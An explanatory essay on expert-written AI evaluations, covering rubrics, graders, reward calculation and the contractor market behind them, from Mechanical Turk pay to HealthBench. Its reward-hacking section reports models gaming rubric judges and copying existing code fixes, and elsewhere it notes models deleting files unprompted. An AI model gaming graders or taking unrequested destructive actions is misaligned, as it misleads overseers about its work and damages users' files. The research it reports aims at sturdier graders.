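# Expert-written evaluations as a scarce input to AI training, and the contractor labour market they create

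## What is human data work, and what did it look like before experts were hired?

Human data work is paid work in which people produce the examples, judgements and tests that AI developers use to train and measure their models. For years most of it was simple and cheap, such as tagging photographs, typing out recordings or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to write *evaluations*, which are tasks paired with a scoring method that a machine can apply repeatedly.

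### What people supply at each stage of training

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers train it in stages, and people contribute something different at each. Suppose developers want a model that can do a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a memo on whether a shopkeeper's commercial lease allows them to leave early and what leaving would cost.

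In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer gathers a vast amount of existing text and trains a model to predict each next token. Nobody writes this text for training. If it includes legal memos, lawyers and students wrote them years earlier for other purposes. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who helped build the open Tülu 3 models, gives an example. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops. Those later stages are called post-training, and they include most human data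 work.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a person writes an instruction and a good answer to it, and the model trains on the pair by the same next-token method. Here the lawyer would write the whole lease memo. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of about 13,000 prompts for which contractors wrote demonstrations. At first the contractors had to invent the prompts too, because customers of the older GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions. Demonstrations like these stay useful fairly well over time because, as Lambert points out, developers use them to train a base model directly. Their value therefore doesn't depend on which version of the model was current when somebody wrote them. A developer needs new ones mainly to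 cover new kinds of request or to set a higher standard.

The third stage relies on an observation Lambert makes in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, that judging an answer is far easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a person reads several answers from the model and ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to give any answer to a prompt a numerical score. The gap between two answers' scores gives the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. In the final step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and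 training pushed the language model towards higher scores.

The labellers' judgements were a noisy signal. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They considered this high, since researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed about as often.

Ratings also become outdated faster than demonstrations do. A ranking of four lease memos reflects the kind of memo one particular model tends to write, and the next model will write differently and have different faults. Ratings therefore work best when the answers come from the current family of models. OpenAI could repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on its best model so far, training a new reward model, and then training a new language model against that. Lambert says a smaller contract for such data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries.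 The buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches.

The fourth stage is *reinforcement learning against a grader*. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The third stage also worked this way, but its scores came from a reward model, which is a model of human taste. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a check on correctness, so the language model earns a reward only when, for instance, its answer to a mathematics problem is right. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs that mostly went wrong, Verma (2026) separates the three kinds of post-training by what they teach a model. Fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program such as a unit test (a short piece of code that checks whether other code works)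 teaches judgement.

A lawyer can list what a good memo on a particular lease must contain, and a second language model can check each of the first model's attempts against the list. A unit test can't grade this kind of work. The lawyer writes the list only once, and it can be reused for every attempt, by this model and by later ones, as long as some attempts succeed and others fail. When all the attempts get the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them.

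### The parts of an evaluation

People in this field use terms loosely. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups and found that even "environment" and "task" overlap in meaning. The definitions below stay close to theirs and to those in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers.

A **task** is one instruction to a model, with the materials it needs and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to advise a supervising partner whether a tenant can leave in March, and at what cost. The materials would be the lease, a few emails from the landlord and the relevant statute. By Anthropic's standard, two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. The instruction must also make clear everything the grader will check. If a memo loses points for leaving out the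 deposit, the instruction has to indicate that the deposit matters. The guide also recommends a reference solution, a known good answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible.

A **grader** is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. A program is enough when the check is mechanical, such as whether a memo gives the correct last date for serving notice. Programs are fast and cheap, but they can fail a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A **model judge**, a language model that checks another model's answer, can score free prose. It is less consistent than a program from one run to the next, and developers have to calibrate it against human experts. Human graders remain the benchmark for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

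The judge works from a **rubric**, a written list of weighted criteria for one task. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of test questions in law and finance, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Each criterion covers a single point and is either true or false of the answer. A lease rubric might award 9 points for spotting that the tenant must give six months' written notice and 5 for estimating the rent still due, and take off 8 for citing a case that doesn't exist. Some criteria carry over from one task to the next. For *LexRubric* (2026), lawyers wrote general criteria, drawn from shared standards for legal answers, and others that fit only the facts of a particular case. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal prose, reports that the leading legal benchmarks adopted task-specific rubrics in 2025. It also notes that a rubric establishes in advance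 what counts as a good performance and who is responsible for that choice.

An **environment** is the simulated software, files and tools in which the model attempts the task. For the memo, it could be a folder of documents, a search tool for case law and a word processor. Most mathematics problems need no environment. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports just one. An environment lets the grader check results instead of relying on the model's report of what it did. If the task is to book a flight, for example, the grader can look for the reservation in the database.

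A **rollout**, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt at the task, from reading the instruction to saving the finished memo. The same model will write a different memo each time, so developers run many rollouts on each task. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave examples of 64 or 128. The **pass rate** is the share of rollouts that succeed.

Developers can use the whole package to measure a model or train it. They increasingly use the same environment code for both, according to Lambert's *Lecture 12* in the same course. Training seems to be by far the larger use. An employee of one start-up that sells environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for measurement by perhaps 10 or 20 to one, though that is a single seller's impression.

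### Developer, vendor and contractor

Three parties usually take part. The *AI developer* trains the model and pays for the data. The *data vendor* recruits and screens people, supervises the work and sells the output. The *contractor* does the work for an hourly rate or a price per task. An *expert contractor* has professional or academic training, like the lawyer in the lease example.

Before work starts, the developer and vendor agree on instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and awkward cases. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to reserve a slot for work in high demand, such as coding or mathematics. The vendor then delivers the data in batches, using the developer's comments on early batches to adjust later ones.

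The contractor may not know much about the other two parties. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, the vendor Surge AI engages its workers through a subsidiary called Data Annotation. The subsidiary's website doesn't mention Surge, whose clients have included OpenAI since 2021 and Anthropic since 2022. Contrary Research puts the workforce at more than a million specialists and generalists in 50 countries, all contractors working remotely on their own equipment.

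Not every arrangement works this way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took on about 40 contractors through the vendor Scale AI and through Upwork, a general marketplace for freelancers. It chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful output and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Developers also build tasks with their own staff, and software companies sometimes help to build environments around their own products. In the older business of simple labelling, the intermediary was often a crowd platform that did not manage the workers, or an outsourcing firm that employed them in offices.

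### Labels in bulk, up to 2023

That older trade is *commodity annotation*, low-paid labelling or rating work that needs no specialist training and that developers buy in bulk. Much of it ran through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small jobs for strangers. In 2010 the most common jobs there were transcription, data collection, image tagging and classification. Audio transcription grew afterwards. The customer, or "requester", sets a price of perhaps a few cents. A worker accepts the job and submits the result, and the requester pays only if they approve it.

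Figures for hourly pay long came from workers' own estimates. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) instead used a browser plug-in that logged when workers accepted and submitted each job. The logs cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million jobs between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

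The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. Unpaid time also lowered workers' hourly earnings, because they searched for jobs, did jobs that requesters then rejected, and gave up on others halfway. The method of counting hours makes little difference, since three methods put the median worker between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour. The sample is a bigger concern, because workers chose to install the plug-in and may not be typical. The platform also served academic researchers and businesses outside AI, so the figure is best read as the going rate for online piecework in general, including labelling for AI.

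Outsourcing centres offered steadier work, but in the best-known case the pay was no higher. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, examined three contracts that OpenAI signed in late 2021 with Sama, a San Francisco firm with an office in Nairobi. Around three dozen employees read passages of text and labelled those that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, but they did not rate a chatbot's answers. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that kept such material out of ChatGPT's replies and helped to remove it from the training text of future models.

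The contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, set a price of $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, according to payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of them. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed the labellers' pay range, putting it at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax without saying which jobs earned the top rate. It said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. Employees said they handled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

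All four employees told Perrigo that the material had left them mentally scarred. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus of about $70 a month that came with explicit content, and the others lost their jobs.

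## What does an expert write, and how does a model learn from it?

Sama's labellers attached categories to passages that other people had written. An expert contractor has to write the task, its supporting documents, a good answer and a way of marking other answers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 professionals did this for 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, a data vendor, produced the set and published it as a test of current models. Much of what Mercor builds for customers is private, so outsiders can't tell whether it gets the same care.

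### From a real job to a finished task

A commission usually starts with a goal, such as reaching the top of a leaderboard. The vendor then works out how many tasks, and of what kind, might get the customer's model there. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, described this process in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

Next, the experts choose work that people in the field do. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time at work. They then put professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or analyst, and had them carry out an invented project over five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer. The teams sent emails, did research, and drafted spreadsheets and slides. The files from each project, 166 on average, became the materials for the tasks. Foody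 describes a faster method for a legal project. A lawyer outlines a case from their own practice and lists the documents it would involve, and AI models help to write them.

The prompt can be short. One banking task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual accounts. The answer is a single number, but the model has to find two files and take the right figure from each. While drafting, the experts ran their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to see what the models got wrong and make the tasks harder.

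The expert also writes a reference answer and a rubric. APEX-Agents has about four criteria per task, all of them essential. Like those in PRBench, they are true-or-false statements. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such criteria "atomic". For the lease memo, "states that the tenant must give six months' written notice" leaves much less to the judge's interpretation than "explains the notice clause clearly". The expert then marks the reference answer against the rubric. If it loses points, either the answer or the rubric contains a mistake.

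A second expert reviews all this and usually finds plenty to change. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria in total. They recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, or about one for every eight criteria. They also looked for valid solutions that the rubric would wrongly fail. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent around 150 hours correcting model-drafted rubrics, and swapped rubrics for the second round. They then made some deliberately half-finished presentations to check whether the rubrics scored them at the right level.

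In a blind solve, an expert who has never seen the task does it from scratch. Vidgen and colleagues had 96 of their tasks blind-solved and found minor faults in the prompt, rubric or accompanying data of 10% of them. They corrected the same faults elsewhere in the set. The solvers took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. A blind solve matters most when no model has completed the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that a pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible.

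The builders then test the grader. Mercor runs ten attempts by the model that the customer wants to improve, and people and software check whether the scores match the quality of the work. For APEX-Agents, experts also made 747 decisions on single criteria without seeing the verdicts of the model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with them on 98.5%. Agreement was probably this high largely because the criteria are short and factual.

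When a bad answer scores well, somebody has to repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. One model writes answers that meet every criterion but do the job badly, and another amends the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. In the paper's simplest example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go.

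### Turning a rubric into a reward

To train on the finished task, a developer has to reduce the judge's verdicts to one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data vendor Scale AI, use a weighted average:

r = (sum of weight × criterion met) / (sum of weights)

"Criterion met" is 1 if the judge accepts the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a task with 20 criteria and a task with 4. A single right-or-wrong check, such as running a unit test or checking the answer to a mathematics problem, has one criterion with a weight of 1, so the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

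Gunjal and colleagues give a weight of 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one and 0.3 to an optional one. A fourth kind, with a weight of 0.9, covers pitfalls, and they phrase it so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Here is how three memos on the shopkeeper's lease might do:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tenant must give six months' written notice (essential) | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
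| Estimates the rent still due (important) | 0.7 | met | not met | not met |
| Explains what happens to the deposit (optional) | 0.3 | not met | not met | met |
| Cites no invented cases (pitfall avoided) | 0.9 | met | met | met |
| Points out of 2.9 | | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task with one another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a study from Huawei, set out the calculation. For each attempt, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

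advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The three memos average 0.66, so memo A has an advantage of about +1.22, memo B has 0 and memo C has −1.22. Training makes the model more likely to produce memo A and less likely to produce memo C, while memo B has no effect. Real groups are larger. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and Yu and colleagues sampled eight.

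A memo's advantage depends on the other attempts as well as on the memo itself. If the model wrote a fourth memo that met all four criteria, the average would rise to 0.74. Training would then push the model away from memo B, although memo B had not changed.

The weighted average can also hide a serious error. A memo that missed the notice period but met the other three criteria would score 1.9 points, the same as memo B, and a shopkeeper who relied on it might serve notice too late. Yu and colleagues deal with this by setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. The APEX-Agents leaderboard counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. For training, though, Vidgen and colleagues think the share of criteria met can be more informative, because it rewards partial progress.

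Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, which they call potentially brittle, but it makes it harder to see where a mark came from. It raised scores on a set of medical questions by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric. Using one generic rubric for every prompt did worse because it missed each question's specific requirements. The model being trained was small, with seven billion parameters, and in the main runs other models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

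### Why the pass rate matters

When the attempts at a task all fail or all pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from those attempts, but the developer still pays for the computing.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one success is roughly one in three over 16 attempts and four in five over 64. Foody's ideal task is a bit easier, one that the model fails on a single attempt but passes once or twice in 16.

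A developer might also drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, presumably because harder tasks are a better use of computing. The model could still learn from the task at that point, since a group of 16 attempts would nearly always include some failures. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable after the model has trained on the others.

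Rubrics reduce the problem, because two memos that both fall short can still get different scores, but many tasks are still too easy. Yu and colleagues ran eight attempts on each of 38,870 questions about images and kept only those where at least one attempt failed an essential criterion. That left 9,551, about a quarter.

Mercor reports that training an open-weight model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 APEX-Agents-style tasks of the right difficulty raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. The figure comes from a company that sells such tasks, and in the Sequoia Capital talk Foody didn't say how Mercor had kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks.

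### HealthBench, a set of rubrics by doctors

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and their main contribution was the rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people trying to trip models up, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

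Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer gets 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for saying why doctors prescribe insulin and 4 for sending her to her own doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points if it makes up clinical information and 2 if the explanation is too technical. The score is the points earned, after deductions, divided by the positive points available. An answer that met all four positive criteria would score 22 out of 22, or 14 out of 22 if it also made up clinical information.

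In the lease example, a memo earned points for avoiding a mistake, so a blank page would score 0.31 because it cites no invented cases, whereas it would score 0 under HealthBench's method. This difference matters for a published score but not for group-relative training, because the two methods' scores for any one task differ only by a constant and a scale. Subtracting the average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

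*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria in those rubrics, physicians had written 35,028 for individual conversations, and the rest were "consensus" criteria shared across conversations. The rubrics ranged from two criteria to 48, with a median of 12, and about 70% of the criteria described something an answer should include. Across all of HealthBench, Inspect Evals classifies 39% of criteria as completeness and 33% as accuracy. The others concern awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

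HealthBench has 34 consensus criteria, which cover behaviour such as recognising an emergency. Each applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it was appropriate there. OpenAI also used these criteria to check its model judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the results, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

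GPT-4.1's macro F1 score, which averages how well it identified met and unmet criteria, was 0.709 out of 1. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion, and physicians agreed with one another within the same range. OpenAI could fairly say that its judge was about as reliable as a second doctor, though a second doctor is not very reliable on these questions and the check covered only the shared criteria. Agreement was similar in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, where two physicians agreed on 75.6% of identically worded criteria.

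Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some doctors marking more strictly than others, and 15.8% to the criterion. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A task writer can supply missing context, for example by giving the patient's age or medication in the prompt, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

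OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, is smaller, and its questions come from clinicians. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians settled each case over three phases of review. The scoring adjusts for answer length, which can affect automated marking.

### When the answer is a change in a spreadsheet

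HealthBench needs no simulated software because the judge can read the whole answer. Office work often produces something a program can inspect. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates.

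*ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench as a set of 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications. Its builders planted misleading records and company rules in the data, and a program checks the final state of the applications against fixed conditions. For the lease memo, the lawyer lists what a good answer would mention, while the expert writing an office workflow has to decide which records to plant, which rules apply and exactly what the files should look like at the end.

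Graders can also check whether the model changed things it should have left alone. The graders in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of work in office software, check that a file opens and that people can still edit it, and they deduct points for unintended changes that somebody would have to repair. To make these graders, experts revised rubrics that a model had drafted, coding agents turned the rubrics into programs, and the builders compared the programs' scores with the experts' item by item until they were close enough. Models sometimes cause such damage. In 36 of the 30,720 attempts at APEX-Agents tasks, a model deleted files, though none of the tasks called for it.

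A simulation is useful only if it behaves like the real thing. One researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that many builders had an AI model hastily make a buggy copy of a website, which left a lot of environments useless.

Many tasks need both kinds of grader. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, has 100 cases in a simulated patient-record system. Programs check what the model did to the record, a judge with a rubric marks its reasoning and notes, and a case counts as a success only if the model passes every check. Yu and colleagues split up the grading of a single answer in a similar way. For the lease memo, a grading model would copy out the notice date from the memo, and a program would compare it with the right date. The grading model isn't given the right date, so it can't credit the memo with something the memo doesn't contain.

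### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the task. A model can learn to do this without intending to. If one of its attempts happens to benefit from the flaw, that attempt gets a high reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient asks how often to go for check-ups after having a stent fitted, and whether the schedule varies by region. A good answer would ask where the patient lives. If the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", an answer can earn the points from the judge by remarking that guidelines differ between regions, even if it never asks where the patient lives or says how often to go. Changing the wording to "asks for the patient's location" closes the loophole.

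To see how common such credit is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the part that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the points in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

One undeserved award can change what a model learns. Suppose memo C says only that "notice requirements should be considered", and the judge accepts this as stating the notice period. Memo C now scores 0.76, and the group average rises to 0.77. Memo B, which does state the six-month period, still scores 0.66. Training now pushes the model away from writing memos like B and barely changes how likely it is to write memos like C.

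*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI study, tracked the problem through whole training runs. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits at first and 65% later on. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the bad credits, the criterion asked for two things and the judge had accepted an answer that met only one. This is a good reason for reviewers to split such criteria.

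A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after training with the better judge. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more false claims.

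The researchers suspect that the balance of the rubrics caused this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is only a correlation, from small models and rubrics written by other models. But HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, has a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include.

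Models can also cheat graders that are programs. In a coding task, the model may find a later version of the project that already contains the fix, and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality in a task was that it resist this sort of cheating, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to check for it.

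## Why did AI developers turn to experts, and what exactly is scarce?

A task that has survived blind solves, reviews and repairs costs far more than a generalist's opinion on which of two answers reads better. AI developers started paying for such tasks for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Good answers and plausible ones

A generalist can tell a clear memo from a muddled one, but would have to work through the lease to notice that a memo gives the shopkeeper the wrong last date for serving notice. They could easily rate a fluent memo with the wrong date above a dull one with the right date, and a reward model trained on such ratings will also give higher scores to fluent memos.

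Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in August 2024 that the reward model is "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It gives high scores to answers that raters tend to like, which aren't always the answers that solve the problem. Developers can't train against it for long, because the language model soon learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Karpathy saw no easy replacement for open-ended work, and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article.

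*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on people who train models for a living, gives a similar account. Chatbots trained on ratings became very good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work, and by 2025 people in the industry worried that progress would level off. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Nobody had an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers paid professionals billions of dollars to write such tests.

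Most of the evidence that models became too good for their raters to assess is testimony of this sort, and some of it suggests that even experts will soon struggle to find mistakes. In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would run out of questions that the best models get wrong. Foody thought that in two or three years Sunstein might need a week of probing to find a mistake. Cowen expected it sooner, perhaps within a year if Sunstein had only fifty questions. A rater with no legal training would have very little chance of finding one.

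### Fields that already had graders

Lambert's observation that judging an answer is easier than writing one doesn't hold for every task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a finished sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it.

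Wei lists five conditions that make training go well:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score tracks quality closely.
- The score can rank solutions from better to worse, as well as pass or fail them.

Mathematics and code already met most of these conditions before developers hired experts in fields such as law. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. One researcher told them that those two fields "kickstarted" the business of building environments and still have the most tasks. Even in code, the existing graders have limits. Another researcher pointed out that many solutions may pass the unit tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

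Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and a rubric does much the same for the lease memo. But experts can still disagree when they grade with a rubric, as HealthBench's physicians did.

In a November 2025 passage that Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy treated verifiability as the best predictor of what a model can learn. The model has to be able to practise, which requires an environment it can reset after each attempt, the capacity to make a great many attempts, and a reward for the good ones. A folder of lease documents easily meets the first two requirements, and the expert's rubric supplies the reward. A real negotiation with the landlord can't be reset, so a rubric alone wouldn't be enough to train a model on it.

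Vendors make the same argument. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, contrasts fast gains in mathematics and code with slow gains in research planning and strategic decisions, where good answers are hard to recognise or can only be judged later. The company sells environments meant to fill that gap.

Missing graders may not explain the whole gap, though. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, along with discussions of what is wrong with it, so there was more text to train models on about software than about most professions. In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay calling for a vast effort to collect training data, Depue thinks models would already be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if they had as much pretraining text and as many reinforcement learning tasks in those fields. The two have tended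 to go together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### What professionals know but haven't written down

A lawyer who reviews leases every week may know which landlords' solicitors will accept a late notice and which clauses they will fight over. Little of this appears in textbooks. Foody told Cowen that in many areas of law the right approach exists mainly in experts' heads. A model can learn it from pretraining text if somebody has published it, but otherwise an expert has to add it to the later training data.

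Depue estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and that developers will soon have used it. Most undocumented procedures and tacit knowledge never reached the internet, and models tend to do badly in fields where such knowledge is missing online.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh gives a less flattering explanation for the same demand: models learn very slowly. A person has heard and read perhaps 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Dwarkesh estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts writing examples and rubrics. For example, vendors advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, although plenty of manuals already explain how and a human trainee would need only an afternoon and some practice to learn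 it.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different tasks. Depue argues that even a far more efficient learner couldn't learn what nobody has recorded. That is true in the example of the landlord's solicitor, but a model that learned as quickly as a person would need very little expert help with Word formatting.

### Tests that didn't match the job

For years AI developers used academic tests to guide their work. Foody's examples are GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He told Cowen that such tests were "wholly disconnected" from what customers wanted, such as a diagnosis, a legal draft or a financial analysis.

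The AI researcher Shunyu Yao, who had nothing to sell, made a similar argument in April 2025, a few months before Foody's company took it up. In the essay *The Second Half*, Yao (2025) wrote that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on university entrance and bar exams, yet the economy had hardly changed. Yao called this the utility problem and thought the most likely cause was that tests differ from real work in basic ways. In a test, the model usually gets one instruction and works alone until it finishes, whereas a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also treat every task as independent. An engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as they come to know it, but a standard test neither lets a model improve in this way nor gives it credit for doing so.

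Nearly all the popular tests of the past decade were objective, quick to mark, easy to run in bulk and low in noise, and Wei doubts that a test without those qualities could have caught on. This helps explain the mismatch, since researchers had good practical reasons to measure what was easy to mark and a lease memo would not have become a popular test while a lawyer had to read every answer.

### The "era of evals"

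*Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025) combines these points into an argument that, in its strongest form, runs as follows. Reinforcement learning now works so well that models will be able to saturate any evaluation, meaning they will score so highly that they can learn nothing more from it. If so, whether a model can do a job depends mainly on whether somebody has built an evaluation for it. AI developers lack relevant evaluations because they have relied on academic tests. The main barrier to using AI agents across the economy is therefore building evaluations "for everything". Building them is a good use of people's time because an evaluation, once built, can replace work that people would otherwise have to repeat.

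Foody has some evidence for the opening premise. Mercor's own benchmark, APEX, tests models on tasks that bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors say take up their time. GPT-5 scored 64% in autumn 2025, which Foody estimated was about 25 to 30 percentage points higher than the previous year's GPT-4o.

Mercor sells evaluations, so Foody would gain a great deal if AI developers believed this. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history* lists all five top AI labs among Mercor's customers. It also describes evaluations as sales material for AI companies, which is a reason to buy them that has little to do with training.

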